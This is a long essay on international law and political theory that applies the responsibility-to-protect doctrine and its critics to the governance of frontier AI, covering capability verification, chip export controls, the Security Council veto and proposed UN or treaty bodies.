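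Inspectors could count the chips in a data centre and read its security logs fairly easily, but establishing what a model can do is harder. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, spoke at a Security Council meeting on AI on 23 September 2026. AsiaOne's *Tech leaders to UN* (2026) reports that he asked governments to agree that AI must not build biological weapons, to set common standards for testing, and to work out how to verify what models are capable of. If a leading developer thinks governments still need to work out how to verify capabilities, inspectors with access to the data centre might not be able to say whether the model was safe.

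Foreigners can do some of this work at home without anyone's consent. President Macron told the General Assembly that countries should be able to audit the AI models they use and not depend on "a handful of private actors", according to Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026). A French institute could test any model on sale in France, but not one that an American company was still using only internally, as OpenAI was with the Medicare agent.

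States can agree to limits without anyone finding that a state has failed, since they would be binding themselves. Luban's responsibility to humanity requires states to cooperate against shared threats, but not to sign any particular treaty. A government could reject a limit on model size because it honestly thought size was a poor measure of danger, but refusing to discuss any limit at all would be much harder to excuse.

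### Sanctions and the American chip rule

Sanctions are the mildest of these claims that don't require the host's consent. The 2001 commissioners set a lower bar for them than for force but did not say where it was. General international law partly fills the gap. A state may always take unfriendly but lawful steps, such as refusing to sell goods it never promised to sell. It may suspend a treaty obligation only in response to another state's breach, and the suspension must be proportionate and aimed at getting that state to comply. Each state judges for itself whether a breach has occurred, but if it is mistaken, its own suspension is unlawful. So no international body has to declare a failure before sanctions begin.

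The United States already restricts another country's AI development in this way. Its rule of 19 November 2026 requires an American licence for advanced chips used in data centres that give "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China or other countries under an American arms embargo, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's briefing *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because somebody there might divert them.

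The United States justified the rule on grounds of its own security. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says that Chinese and other restricted customers should not be able to evade export controls by renting computers in third countries, and that sensitive technology must not be used in ways that threaten American national security. It does not accuse China of failing to control its developers, and it names no safety measure that China could take to have the restriction lifted. Sanctions for irresponsible conduct would have to end when the conduct improved, but this rule applies the same restriction to every laboratory in China, however careful it is.

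A chip embargo is also an unusually strong sanction. A country that can neither make nor buy enough advanced chips cannot train the largest models, so an embargo may stop the work almost as effectively as an attack would. The 2001 Commission thought that sanctions hinder a state's dealings with the outside world but do not physically stop what it does at home, which is one reason people worry less about them than about force. That reason applies less to a chip embargo, so foreigners should have better proof before imposing one than they need for most sanctions.

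The commissioners also warned that blanket sanctions hurt civilians far more than leaders. Cutting off a whole country's access to advanced chips would hurt its universities and hospitals, so it would be fairer to first ban the products of the developer at fault or exclude the country's government from international scientific bodies.

### Who may authorise force

States need permission to use force, but not to ask questions or withhold goods. The 2001 Commission devoted the sixth chapter of its report to who could give that permission. It found the Security Council unrepresentative and noted that no court can review the Council's decisions, but it had "absolutely no doubt" that no other body was better suited to the task. It wanted the Council to check the facts and answer requests for intervention promptly. It also noted that the Secretary-General can raise a matter with the Council under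 Article 99 of the UN Charter.

If the Council refuses or delays, the chapter offers two fallbacks. One is an emergency special session of the General Assembly, which can meet within 24 hours. The other is action by a regional organisation within its own area, as long as it then asks the Council for approval. The Council had approved West African operations in Liberia and Sierra Leone after they had begun.

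The commissioners nearly failed to agree on what should happen if both fallbacks failed. Evans recalls that Lee Hamilton, a former US congressman, was the last to join the consensus, in the final hour of the final meeting. Hamilton's difficulty was whether a coalition could lawfully bypass the Council when a veto blocked action that most of the world thought justified. The other members sent Evans and Hamilton, both former politicians, into a back room to settle it. They compromised by upholding the rules while recognising that states might sometimes break them for good cause. The report therefore warns the Council that the UN's standing would suffer if a coalition bypassed it, met all the other criteria and succeeded, but does not say that such an intervention would be lawful.

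Evans now finds this wording "rather tortured" and prefers to compare the coalition to a driver who runs a red light because his wife is giving birth in the back seat. The driver admits the offence and asks for a lighter sentence. This comparison is clearer than the original compromise because it keeps the law intact and makes the intervener explain itself. But a driver has to persuade a judge, while a permanent member of the Council can veto any penalty. The plea would also be much harder to assess for AI. If a coalition destroyed a data centre to prevent an accident, nobody could tell afterwards whether the accident would have happened, whereas the harm is already visible once a massacre has begun.

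### The veto

The UN Security Council can impose sanctions or authorise force only if none of its five permanent members vetoes the decision. The United States and China, which lead in frontier AI, are both permanent members, so each could veto a finding against itself or a country it wanted to protect. The Council could therefore rule against a small state that had failed to control a reckless developer, but not against the two states where most of the dangerous work would be done.

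Neither state seems likely to waive this protection. Global Times reports that President Trump rejected any "globalist scheme" for controlling AI in his September 2026 speech to the General Assembly. His science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the Security Council the next day that worries about controlling AI were no reason to constrain it with a new global structure. China's ambassador, Fu Cong, instead warned against technological blocs that force countries to take sides, and said that every country should be free to choose the AI it wants, AsiaOne reports. Fu's position leaves more room for work through the UN, but it does not suggest that Beijing would accept a verdict on its own developers.

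The Charter has one partial remedy in Article 27, which requires a party to a dispute to abstain when the Council votes on settling it peacefully, including votes to investigate it. If Australia had brought the Medicare breach to the Council as a dispute, the United States should in principle have abstained. But Council members have mostly ignored this rule for decades, and it does not apply to votes on sanctions or force.

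Other remedies depend on restraint. The 2001 Commission supported a code of conduct suggested to it by a senior representative of one of the permanent members. A permanent member would agree not to veto action against a humanitarian crisis that had majority support, unless it claimed that its own vital interests were at stake. The United States and China would both immediately make that claim about frontier AI, and nobody could overrule them. The commissioners added that states which insist on keeping their vetoes are badly placed to complain when another state's veto blocks them. An American government that wanted to act against a Chinese project without the Council's approval would have this problem.

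In 2015 France and Mexico proposed that the permanent members of the UN Security Council give up the veto in cases of mass atrocity, and a group of smaller states drafted a similar code for all Council members. More than 100 states have signed the code, including Britain and France but not China, Russia or the United States. Neither the proposal nor the code would cover an AI project that was run carelessly.

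Since April 2022, the General Assembly has had to hold a debate within ten working days of any Security Council veto, which would include a veto on AI. The Assembly cannot overturn the veto, but other members are likely to ask the state that cast it for its reasons, so foreigners who could not get a ruling from the Council might at least get an explanation.

### The General Assembly and the UN's AI bodies

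No state has a veto in the General Assembly, where an emergency special session could recommend action by a two-thirds majority. The recommendation would carry moral and political weight but would not be binding. The Assembly can also appoint investigators. In 2016 it set up a body to collect evidence of crimes in Syria, despite opposition from Russia and the Syrian government. The body had no access to Syria for years, but it built a large archive because refugees, satellites and smuggled documents supplied much of what it needed. Investigating an AI company without access would be harder, unless employees were willing to talk.

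The Assembly could also ask the International Court of Justice what states owe one another over dangerous AI, as it did about climate change. The Court's answer would not bind states, and the Court might not decide whether any particular state had failed. But it could settle whether the duty to prevent harm covers frontier AI, which lawyers now dispute. Requesting an opinion seems to be the most useful step other states could take without the agreement of the United States or China.

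In August 2025 the Assembly created two bodies on AI by consensus. One is a scientific panel of 40 experts, whom the Assembly appointed in February 2026 although the United States voted against them. The panel published a preliminary report on 1 July 2026. One of its chairs, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, said that science cannot currently guarantee that more capable AI will not cause catastrophic harm.

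The panel can assess evidence, but its reports cannot prescribe policy, and it has no right to enter a laboratory or demand a company's records. It could still affect what counts as failure. If the panel found that a certain kind of test is dangerous unless the model is cut off from the internet, a government that let its companies run such tests with internet access could not easily claim it had no reason to know of the risk.

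The panel would be unwise to go further and name the governments at fault. Tony Oweke, who negotiated on AI at the UN for 134 developing countries, argues in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that such bodies lose authority if they fail to balance scientific independence with political legitimacy. Governments would probably fight over who sat on the panel if they expected it to judge them.

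The other body is an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, with more than 4,200 participants from nearly 170 states. EJIL:Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026) finds that many speakers called for some coordination of rules but said very little about which forum should stop AI development from threatening peace or security. The recurring theme was access to the technology, a reasonable priority for countries that have little of it. But this means most governments did not use the Dialogue to call the leading AI states to account.

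South Korea and Saint Kitts and Nevis will chair the next Dialogue in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027. Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026) explains that the chairs must also hold consultations between governments to agree on "common understandings on priority areas". These will feed into a September 2027 review of the UN's agreement on digital technology. According to the chairs of the first Dialogue, governments still disagree about the form any AI institutions should take. Outsiders can therefore raise claims at the Dialogue, but it cannot establish what happened in a laboratory or bind a state.

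### An international AI agency

In September 2026 more than 20 world leaders called for mandatory safety tests, shared incident reporting and possibly a UN-backed institution to oversee frontier models, according to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026). António Guterres wanted a multilateral framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight. A candidate to succeed him as UN secretary-general compared regulating AI to regulating nuclear weapons, according to Digital Journal's *Candidate for UN chief calls for AI regulation akin to nuclear weapons* (2026). In 2023 OpenAI's leaders suggested that the world would probably need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) for superintelligence, with powers to inspect systems and require audits.

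Unlike the existing UN bodies, an agency of this kind could send inspectors into laboratories to find facts, and its board could decide whether a state had broken its commitments. But an agency modeled on the IAEA would share two of its weaknesses. First, the NPT requires inspections only of states without nuclear weapons, while the United States and China let the IAEA into civilian sites that they have offered for inspection. An AI agency with the same exemption could not require inspections in the two states that matter most. Second, when the IAEA's board finds a state in breach and the state will not cooperate, the board reports the matter to the Security Council, where the veto applies again.

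In 2023 the political scientist Robert Trager and colleagues proposed a design that avoids the Council. An international organisation would certify countries whose AI regulation met agreed standards. Members would refuse to import goods with AI from uncertified countries anywhere in their supply chains. This comes closest to a procedure for deciding that a state has failed, because the organisation would judge governments rather than companies. Members would enforce its decisions through their own laws, so no state could veto them.

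The scheme would work only if enough large economies took part. If the EU, Japan and India joined, an American company might lose more by staying uncertified than by accepting stricter rules at home, which would give it a reason to lobby Washington for them. But the United States could retaliate with tariffs or withhold its most capable models, and countries that depend on those models might back down first. Members would also find it hard to trace which AI system had contributed to a product. Still, unlike an agency that needs the consent of the leading AI states, the scheme could start with a group of willing states.

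### Force and deterrence

The doctrine's criteria leave almost no room for force. The test of reasonable prospects rules out force against the United States or China. Attackers of a smaller state would normally need the Council's approval, clear evidence of likely mass killing, and good reason to think that peaceful pressure would fail. Peaceful pressure ought to work on a small state that imports all its advanced chips.

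Another argument for attacking AI projects is based on self-preservation rather than responsibility. In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang described "mutual assured AI malfunction". A state that tried to dominate the world through AI could expect its rivals to sabotage the project, at first by hacking and in the extreme case by bombing data centres, and this prospect should deter it from trying. The rivals would act because they feared that the project would threaten their survival, whether it succeeded or got out of control. They would not have to show that the other state had breached any duty, so they could target a reckless or careful project just as easily.

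## Does conditional sovereignty license powerful states to interfere?

Critics of conditional sovereignty worry more about powerful states that interfere in weaker ones and call it help than about rivals who sabotage a foreign AI project and admit they are protecting themselves. Abdelaziz Bouteflika gave two reasons for this worry in 1999, and *The Sunset of Humanitarian Intervention* (Weiss, 2004) quotes both. The better-known reason is that sovereignty is the last defence of the weak in an unequal world. The other is that countries like Algeria were "not taking part in the decision-making process of the Security Council".

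### Ayoob on who decides

Mohammed Ayoob, an Indian-born political scientist who taught in the United States, developed this complaint in a 2002 essay. Somebody must judge that a state has failed in its duties before it can lose its protection. Defenders of conditional sovereignty usually name the international community as the judge, but that community has no parliament. In practice the Security Council decides, or a few strong states do if the Council is divided, and they choose their cases partly by their own interests. Ayoob added that most of the states they judge are young and still establishing control over their territory, a process that was also very violent in Europe. He feared that the world would again be split into civilised countries with secure sovereignty and uncivilised ones whose sovereignty depends on good behaviour.

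Weiss, the 2001 Commission's research director, counts Ayoob among its harshest opponents but notes that even he granted the concept "considerable moral force". Ayoob did not oppose every intervention, but he wanted a more representative body, without a veto, to authorise them.

The point about young states is weak, because the massacres that helped to build France or Germany were still wrong. The question of who decides is much harder to dismiss, and supporters of conditional sovereignty raise it too. Etzioni (2016), an American sociologist, accepts that a state's immunity from intervention should depend on its conduct, but he wants the international community to specify which failures justify an armed response and which agency may determine that one has occurred.

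### Mamdani on the right to punish

The Ugandan political scientist Mahmood Mamdani argues in *The New Humanitarian Order* that people under foreign protection also lose their rights as citizens. In his account, citizens of a sovereign state can make demands on it, and change it, because together they have a right to govern themselves, whereas people whom foreigners protect have only a claim to survive. The humanitarian order therefore "turns citizens into wards" who cannot vote out their protectors. Mamdani thinks sovereignty still holds in most of the world, but that outsiders are suspending it in more and more of Africa and the Middle East.

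Mamdani then compares two counterinsurgency campaigns that began in 2003, by the United States in Iraq and by Sudan in Darfur. Both were brutal to civilians, but the United States called the Sudanese campaign genocide and treated its own as ordinary war. Outsiders tend to demand intervention only where they have named a genocide, so whoever controls the use of that label can choose the target. Mamdani sees the same bias in the International Criminal Court. All four countries it was then investigating were African, and Washington had no major objection to any of the investigations.

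The phrase "right to punish" comes from the title of a later chapter, *Responsibility to protect or right to punish* (2011). *Mamdani Responds to His Critics III* gives the clearest account of the reasoning behind it. The Nuremberg trials could punish Nazi leaders because the Allies had won the war. In South Africa neither side had won, and the people whom a court would have tried were the people who had to agree to end apartheid. The negotiators therefore traded amnesty for political reform. Mamdani wanted a similar settlement in Darfur, and thought that a warrant for Sudan's president, Omar al-Bashir, would make one harder to reach. He still held the government responsible for an unjustifiable massacre of civilians.

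This is a serious argument against prosecuting leaders during a war, but a weaker one against outside pressure in general. Mamdani dismisses sanctions and disinvestment as steps in a "war dance", yet foreigners had used both against apartheid South Africa, whose settlement is his model. A review published by the Carnegie Endowment finds simple errors in his book on Darfur and criticises him for portraying the Sudanese, both victims and perpetrators, as less powerful than they are. The second criticism matters for his theory because a government able to organise mass killing is hardly a helpless ward.

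### Chomsky at the General Assembly

The General Assembly held its first debate on the doctrine in July 2009. A panel of academics there struggled to agree on whether anyone could apply it fairly, according to the United Nations' *Press Conference on General Assembly Dialogue on Responsibility to Protect* (2009). One panelist was the American linguist Noam Chomsky, a lifelong critic of his country's foreign policy. His statement, *The Responsibility to Protect* (2009), begins with the Greek historian Thucydides' maxim that powerful states do what they like and weak ones have to bear it. Chomsky argues that nearly everyone who uses force claims to be protecting somebody, as Japan did in Manchuria, Mussolini in Ethiopia and Hitler in Czechoslovakia.

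Chomsky's best legal authority is the 1949 judgment in which the International Court of Justice held Albania responsible for the mines in its waters. After two British destroyers struck the mines, the British navy swept the area without permission, partly to collect evidence. The court condemned the sweep too. It saw the supposed right of intervention as "the manifestation of a policy of force" that only the most powerful states would be able to use. So Albania owed Britain a duty, but Britain had no right to enforce it alone.

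Chomsky says the 2005 text respects this principle because it leaves the use of force to the Security Council. He thinks states accepted it so easily because it added almost nothing to what they had already agreed. He objects mainly to the Commission's fallback of action by regional organisations within their "area of jurisdiction". NATO is the only such body that decides for itself how far its area extends, and had already extended it to the Balkans and Afghanistan. This is a good objection to the 2001 report, but governments left the fallback out of the 2005 text.

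Even the 2005 version is safe from abuse by powerful states only if the Security Council is neutral, and Chomsky denies that it is. He counts 43 American vetoes in the previous quarter-century, against ten by Britain and four by Russia. Russia has since cast many more, often over Syria, which also supports his point. But because a veto blocks action, these figures show only that strong states can protect their allies, not that they use the Council to attack weak states.

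His strongest example of selectivity is East Timor, which Indonesia occupied from 1975 with diplomatic and military support from the United States and its allies. Indonesia quickly withdrew when President Clinton ended American participation in September 1999, so stopping the killing required neither bombing nor sanctions. Outsiders who look for someone to punish can easily overlook what they could achieve by ending their own support for the abuses.

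Intervening selectively shows that governments have motives other than the one they announce, but not that they should have let people die where they did intervene. Chomsky himself concludes that the doctrine could become a "valuable tool" for popular movements, as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights has been even though states often ignore it.

### Orford on executive authority

The Australian lawyer Anne Orford raises a problem that would remain even if every intervener were honest. In *International authority and the responsibility to protect* (2011), she traces the idea that whoever actually protects people has authority over them. This idea has tended to appear during civil wars and revolutions. Thomas Hobbes used it in seventeenth-century England to argue that people should obey the ruler who could keep them safe, even if they disputed that ruler's right to rule.

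On her account, UN officials acted on this idea long before 2001. As the European empires withdrew, Dag Hammarskjöld, then Secretary-General, expanded peacekeeping, fact-finding and help with running new states, although the Charter contains little about such work and does not mention peacekeeping. The responsibility to protect later provided a justification for these practices. It is also meant to make them automatic, producing what Orford, quoting its supporters, calls an "international reflex" whenever officials make decisions about people at risk.

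Sovereignty as responsibility holds that people need protection, but it doesn't settle which of two rival governments is entitled to provide it. This problem arose in the Congo in September 1960, when the president and the prime minister, Patrice Lumumba, each claimed to have dismissed the other. UN officials closed the airports and the radio station to prevent violence. The closure hurt Lumumba more, because he depended on the radio and on flying in loyal troops, while the president could broadcast from across the river in Brazzaville. The officials may well have meant only to keep people safe, but they could not do so without affecting who governed.

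### Libya in 2011

In February 2011, Libyans began protesting against Muammar Gaddafi, who had ruled since 1969, and his forces fired on the crowds. The Security Council imposed an arms embargo and referred the situation to the International Criminal Court. When government troops neared the rebel city of Benghazi, where Gaddafi promised to show no mercy, the Council adopted Resolution 1973 on 17 March by ten votes to none. Brazil, China, Germany, India and Russia abstained.

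Resolution 1973 demanded a ceasefire and created a no-fly zone. It authorised states to take "all necessary measures" to protect civilians and civilian-populated areas under threat of attack, but ruled out a foreign occupation force. It did not authorise the removal of Gaddafi.

French, British and American forces attacked two days later and stopped the advance on Benghazi. NATO then took command and continued bombing until the end of October. Its aircraft struck Gaddafi's command centres and his troops while rebels advanced across the country. France dropped weapons to the rebels, and Qatar sent them arms and soldiers. In April the American, British and French leaders wrote that their mandate was not to remove Gaddafi by force, but that NATO had to continue its operations as long as he held power. On 20 October NATO aircraft hit his convoy as he fled Sirte, and rebels caught and killed him.

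The African Union had tried to mediate. It complained that its envoys were refused permission to fly to Tripoli as the bombing began. In April, Gaddafi accepted its ceasefire plan, but the rebels rejected it because it left him in power.

The best defence of NATO is that civilians would have stayed in danger as long as Gaddafi had an army. Jennifer Welsh, a Canadian scholar who was the UN's special adviser on the doctrine from 2013, describes the dilemma in *The Responsibility to Protect after Libya & Syria*. If outside forces leave without dealing with the deeper cause of a threat, the threat may return, but dealing with that cause takes them beyond their mandate. This explains why NATO carried on, but its members should still have asked the Council for a wider mandate. A permanent member would probably have vetoed the request, which suggests that some of the states that abstained in March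 had never agreed to a change of government.

The number of people the intervention saved is also uncertain. A British parliamentary committee concluded in 2016 that the British government had failed to see that the threat to civilians was overstated. Welsh cites Roland Paris's observation that the only evidence of a successful rescue is that atrocities did not happen, while everybody can see the damage it causes. In Libya that damage included years of fighting among armed groups after Gaddafi's death.

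A post on the blog of the University of Oxford Faculty of Law (2019) describes the intervention in Libya as an imitation of criminal justice, in which outsiders combined condemnation, court proceedings and military force to punish wrongdoing. The International Criminal Court issued a warrant for Gaddafi in June 2011, during the war. The warrant gave him another reason not to step down, as Mamdani would have predicted.

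### The Brazilian and Chinese proposals

In September 2011, Brazil's president, Dilma Rousseff, told the UN General Assembly that people talked a lot about the responsibility to protect but very little about responsibility in protecting. That November, Brazil circulated a concept note at the UN called "Responsibility while protecting". In 2012 Ruan Zongze, of a research institute attached to China's foreign ministry, proposed "responsible protection". Under both proposals, force could sometimes be justified, but the states using it would be subject to controls.

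| | Brazil's proposal, 2011 | Ruan's proposal, 2012 |
|---|---|---|
| Before force | Exhaust peaceful means and assess the likely consequences of acting | Exhaust diplomatic and political means |
| Who may authorise it | The Security Council or, exceptionally, the General Assembly | The Security Council |
| Limits on the operation | Keep to the letter and spirit of the mandate, and never cause more harm than it prevents | Protect innocent people, not a party or armed group, and never use protection to overthrow a government |
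| Oversight | The Council monitors how states interpret and carry out its resolutions | The UN supervises the operation, evaluates it and holds the protectors accountable |
| Afterwards | No specific duty | The protectors help to rebuild |

In Libya, Brazil's rules would have required NATO to report on its actions and explain how each stage served civilians. Ruan's would have gone further and forbidden NATO to fight as the rebels' ally. Western governments received the Brazilian note coolly, chiefly because it originally allowed force only after every other option had been tried and had failed. A massacre can be over before diplomats have tried them all. Brazil softened this requirement in 2012. Ruan's ban on overthrowing governments has a similar difficulty, since soldiers sometimes cannot protect a town without destroying the army that is shelling it, and the government may fall as a result.

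Oversight is the most valuable part of both proposals, but a veto could block it. If the Council had voted in June 2011 on a resolution to end NATO's mandate, the United States, Britain or France could have vetoed it. Welsh recommends reporting requirements and "sunset clauses" that make the Council review an operation regularly, which suggests a way round this. If the mandate expired unless the Council renewed it, the interveners would need nine votes and no veto to continue. But Russia or China could then end a rescue halfway through, and a besieged government would know how long it had to hold out.

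### How the doctrine's defenders reply

Evans denies that the doctrine encourages intervention, because the Commission set very strict conditions for using force. Weiss uses the Iraq war to test that claim. Saddam Hussein's record might have met the just-cause threshold, but he thinks the invasion failed the criteria of right intention, last resort, proportional means, reasonable prospects and proper authority. The criteria would therefore have ruled out the war that critics most often cite. The World Summit left out most of these criteria, so this reply defends the Commission's version of the doctrine much better than the version states adopted.

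Ramesh Thakur, an Indian scholar who sat on the Commission, insists in *Reflections on R2P as a New Normative Settling Point* that the doctrine is different from humanitarian intervention. He has long argued that strong states will intervene anyway, so the real choice is whether they do so under agreed rules. The history Chomsky cites supports him, since Japan and Italy invaded their neighbours without a UN doctrine. But a respectable justification can still make it easier to win support for an invasion at home and among allies, and Thakur's argument works only if the rules actually restrain strong states.

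Defenders also point to Africa. Sub-Saharan states did the most to win agreement in 2005, and the African Union's founding treaty had already given it a right to intervene in member states in grave circumstances. Weiss reports that the treaty sets lower thresholds for intervention than the Commission did. Chomsky replies that the African Union has no overwhelmingly powerful member to fear, whereas the Organization of American States, which includes the United States, forbids intervention for any reason. Both points can be true. African governments plainly wanted action against atrocities, which refutes the claim that the idea is simply Western, but they did not necessarily want NATO to take it. South Africa, Nigeria and Gabon voted for Resolution 1973, and South Africa later protested bitterly about how NATO had used it.

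Alex Bellamy argues that misuse does not refute a norm, and that a norm can help people recognise misuse. When Russia invoked the responsibility to protect for its war in Georgia in 2008, other governments rejected the claim and could say which requirements it failed, but their rejection did not get Russian troops out of Georgia. Mares suggests that Russia's talk of protecting its co-nationals abroad may be meant to win over right-wing nationalists as well as to mock Western hypocrisy. If so, diplomats will not impress that audience by showing that Russia has misread the doctrine.

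Another reply is that the world suffers from too little intervention. Weiss cites a Red Cross survey of civilians in twelve war-torn societies, in which two-thirds wanted more intervention and only a tenth wanted none. Singer and Pawnday say that fears that the doctrine was too permissive might have made sense just after the intervention in Libya, but that governments have since mostly failed to act. The survey is strong evidence because the respondents were the people at risk. But people who want intervention may still care a good deal about who intervenes and how long they stay.

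Welsh thinks critics apply the wrong test when they treat uneven military action as proof of failure. In her view, states have a "duty of conduct" that requires them to identify atrocities and deliberate on how to respond, but not to respond the same way each time. In Guinea, diplomacy, travel bans and the threat of prosecution helped prevent further massacres after September 2009 without an invasion. Her account is realistic, but a government can fulfil a duty to deliberate by holding a meeting, so that duty alone gives little comfort to people in danger.

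### Is the doctrine immune to criticism?

In 2022 the political scientist Christopher Hobson accused the doctrine's academic supporters of placing it beyond moral criticism. He argued that they treat its good aim as proof that the doctrine is good, so its critics seem to be defending massacres. He also argued that they blame the outcome in Libya on how states carried out the intervention rather than on the doctrine. Aidan Hehir, a long-standing critic, supported the charge in 2024 in an exchange in the *Journal of Intervention and Statebuilding*. Jeremy Moses went further, using the war in Gaza to argue that the doctrine was partisan but presented as universal.

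Richard Illingworth answered in the same exchange that the doctrine is flawed but still needed. Hobson's picture of its supporters is too simple, since Evans backed the Brazilian proposal, Welsh called for new controls on interveners, and others studied what the war had done to Libyans. New Lines Institute's *The Responsibility to Protect and the New Moral Minimum* treats continuing argument as progress, on the grounds that a clearer rule would either leave vulnerable people unprotected or promise them more than anyone will enforce.

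But the complaint has some merit. If supporters credit the doctrine when diplomacy works in Guinea and blame the Security Council when it fails in Syria, no event can count against the doctrine. Jason Ralph, a British scholar, proposes a better approach, treating the doctrine as a hypothesis about how to protect people when states disagree. If researchers then found that sanctions rarely help, for example, supporters would have to stop recommending them. Advocates of AI safety rules would do well to treat their own proposals the same way. A government that doubts a proposed treaty may have found a real fault in it, and is not necessarily indifferent to catastrophe.

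### Weak claimants and strong developers

In the critics' examples, strong states act against weak ones. Claims over frontier AI would often be made by weaker states against stronger ones, because the leading developers are in the United States and China and most of the people they might endanger live elsewhere. It would be absurd, for example, to accuse Australians of imperialism for asking why nobody told them about the Medicare breach for nearly three months.

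Weaker states have made such claims before. In *The South, the West, and the meanings of humanitarian intervention in history*, Quinton-Brown describes a radical Third World practice, left out of standard histories of intervention, of trying to save strangers from colonialism and extreme racism. African and Asian governments pressed for sanctions on South Africa, despite resistance from Britain and the United States, in a campaign against apartheid that took decades. Thucydides' maxim suggests that strong states will ignore a similar claim over AI, but it gives weaker states no reason to withhold one.

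Some claimants, however, are powerful states. When the United States restricts Chinese AI in the name of safety, or China restricts American AI, the restriction may also help the claimant's own companies. Ruan's rule that protection must serve people rather than a party is a useful test of such restrictions. A measure that protects people should end once the danger does, but the American chip rule of November 2026 has no provision for ending it then.

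Uneven treatment would also be harder to excuse than it is with military intervention. Welsh explains that Western governments judged they could not mount a successful operation in Darfur in 2004 and 2005, partly because of their commitments in Iraq and Afghanistan. Requesting information from an AI developer requires no troops. If governments demand test results from a developer in Brazil but not from a more advanced one in California, they cannot claim that the second request was too difficult to make. Their only excuse would be that they feared the response.

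### Rules that bind only later entrants

The charge of imperialism applies again if the leading states write rules that mainly restrict everyone else. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, for example, recognises as nuclear-weapon states only those that had exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967, and India has refused to join partly for that reason.

A treaty on AI could do the same without naming any country. Suppose that from 2028 an international body must approve a developer's safety tests before the developer can train a model above a certain size, but companies may keep selling models they have already trained. American and Chinese companies would go on earning money from large models that nobody had examined. A Brazilian company would have to pay for the tests before it earned anything, even if its model were no more capable than one Americans had used for years. The treaty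 would recreate the division Mamdani describes between states with full sovereignty and states under supervision.

The leading states could argue that a newcomer has less experience and may make more mistakes. That might justify closer checks on the newcomer, but it cannot justify exempting older models, which have far more users and so more chances to do harm. A fairer treaty would apply the same tests to models already on sale and withdraw those that failed. It would not give poorer countries easier tests, because people abroad would face the same danger whoever built the model. The leading states could instead help pay for testing, since it would protect their people too.

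Inspection raises Orford's problem, because the officials who judge what is safe would gain power over the countries they visit, and others might use those officials for their own purposes. In the 1990s, American intelligence agencies used the UN's weapons inspections in Iraq to eavesdrop on Saddam Hussein's security services, which went well beyond looking for weapons. Inspectors in an AI laboratory could learn a company's trade secrets as well as its safety practices. A country with no leading developers would have little chance to inspect anyone in return. It would therefore have good reason to insist on a Brazilian-style duty to report and on a mandate that expires unless the members, including that country, vote to renew it.

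## Does conditional sovereignty leave room for national self-determination?

Ayoob would have accepted outside judgement from a more representative body. Other critics reject conditional sovereignty whoever the judge is, because they think it rests on a mistaken view of sovereignty. Michael Walzer, Jean Cohen and Philip Cunliffe value sovereignty because it lets a people govern itself, and they fear that outside claims weaken that right. Jeremy Moses, a political scientist in New Zealand, thinks sovereignty is a fact of power that no duty can limit.

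### Walzer's presumption of fit

Four reviewers of *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), by the American political philosopher Walzer, complained that it protected tyrannies from intervention. One of them, David Luban, proposed the idea of responsibility to humanity nearly forty years later. In *The Moral Standing of States* (1980), Walzer replied that he was defending political communities, not governments. He argued that people who share a history have a right to live under institutions they have worked out among themselves.

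Walzer defines a state as the union of a people and its government. Citizens deal with their government directly, so they can judge it and rebel, but foreigners deal with the state as a whole. They know too little about its history, loyalties and resentments to deny that the union is real. They must therefore presume a "fit" between people and government, and expect the citizens to resist an invasion. Even if a government is illegitimate at home, foreigners must act as if it were legitimate by not making war on it.

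Walzer's example is Nicaragua, where the Sandinista rebels lost their first campaign against the Somoza dictatorship in September 1978. Luban thought foreigners should have rescued them. Walzer pointed out that the rebels spent the following months winning wider support and had to make commitments about the regime they would build. They won in the summer of 1979. A foreign army would have cut this bargaining short and decided, with whichever faction it backed, what kind of government would follow.

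Walzer then considers a hypothetical intervention without bloodshed. A revolution in Algeria has produced a repressive religious dictatorship with deep roots in Algerian culture. The Swedish government has a chemical that, if added to the water supply, would turn every Algerian into a Swedish-style social democrat with no sense of loss. Walzer assumes that his readers much prefer Swedish politics, but he is certain that the Swedes should not use the chemical, because the Algerians' religion and politics have a value for the Algerians themselves that foreigners' preferences cannot override.

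Walzer's presumption against intervention lapses in three situations. Foreigners may help a nation fighting to leave a larger state, counter another power's intervention in a civil war, or act against a government that is massacring or enslaving its people. In 1980 he added mass expulsion to the third exception. That exception overlaps with the 2001 Commission's just-cause threshold, so he is closer to the Commission than he first appears. But his list omits neglect and inability, which the Commission included.

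The best reply is that Walzer's argument protects a people's choices about its own life. Suppose instead that an Algerian factory releases a chemical and the wind carries it to Sweden. Algerians may put up with the fumes because of the factory's place in Algerian life, but that gives Swedes no reason to accept them. Foreigners' ignorance also matters less here, because even if the Swedes understand little about Algerian politics, they probably know more than the Algerians about the fumes' effects in Sweden.

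Another of the four reviewers, Charles Beitz, had argued that states were too interdependent to count as separate political arenas. Walzer answered that they were still relatively self-enclosed. In Yugoslavia, Cuba and Iran, local politics had changed each country's course more than any foreign decision short of invasion could have. This is a good reason to let Iranians choose Iran's constitution. However, a country can be largely self-enclosed and still contain a factory or an AI laboratory whose accidents cross borders.

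Walzer's theory also restricts outside interference less than some defenders of sovereignty would like. In a footnote, he rules out foreign control of a country's constitutional arrangements but not "every use of diplomatic and economic pressure". Requests for information, inspections and even some sanctions are therefore compatible with his theory.

### Cohen's defence of sovereign equality

Jean Cohen, an American political theorist, is concerned more with foreigners' legal relationship to the state they judge than with what they can know about it. In *Whose Sovereignty?* (2004), she argues against the view that global governance has made sovereignty obsolete. Sovereign equality gives every state the same legal standing and a part in making international law. She fears that if lawyers abandon this principle, a powerful state could more easily present its own will as the law of humanity.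 She wants international law to protect both human rights and sovereign equality through stronger and reformed institutions, without returning to sovereignty as control.

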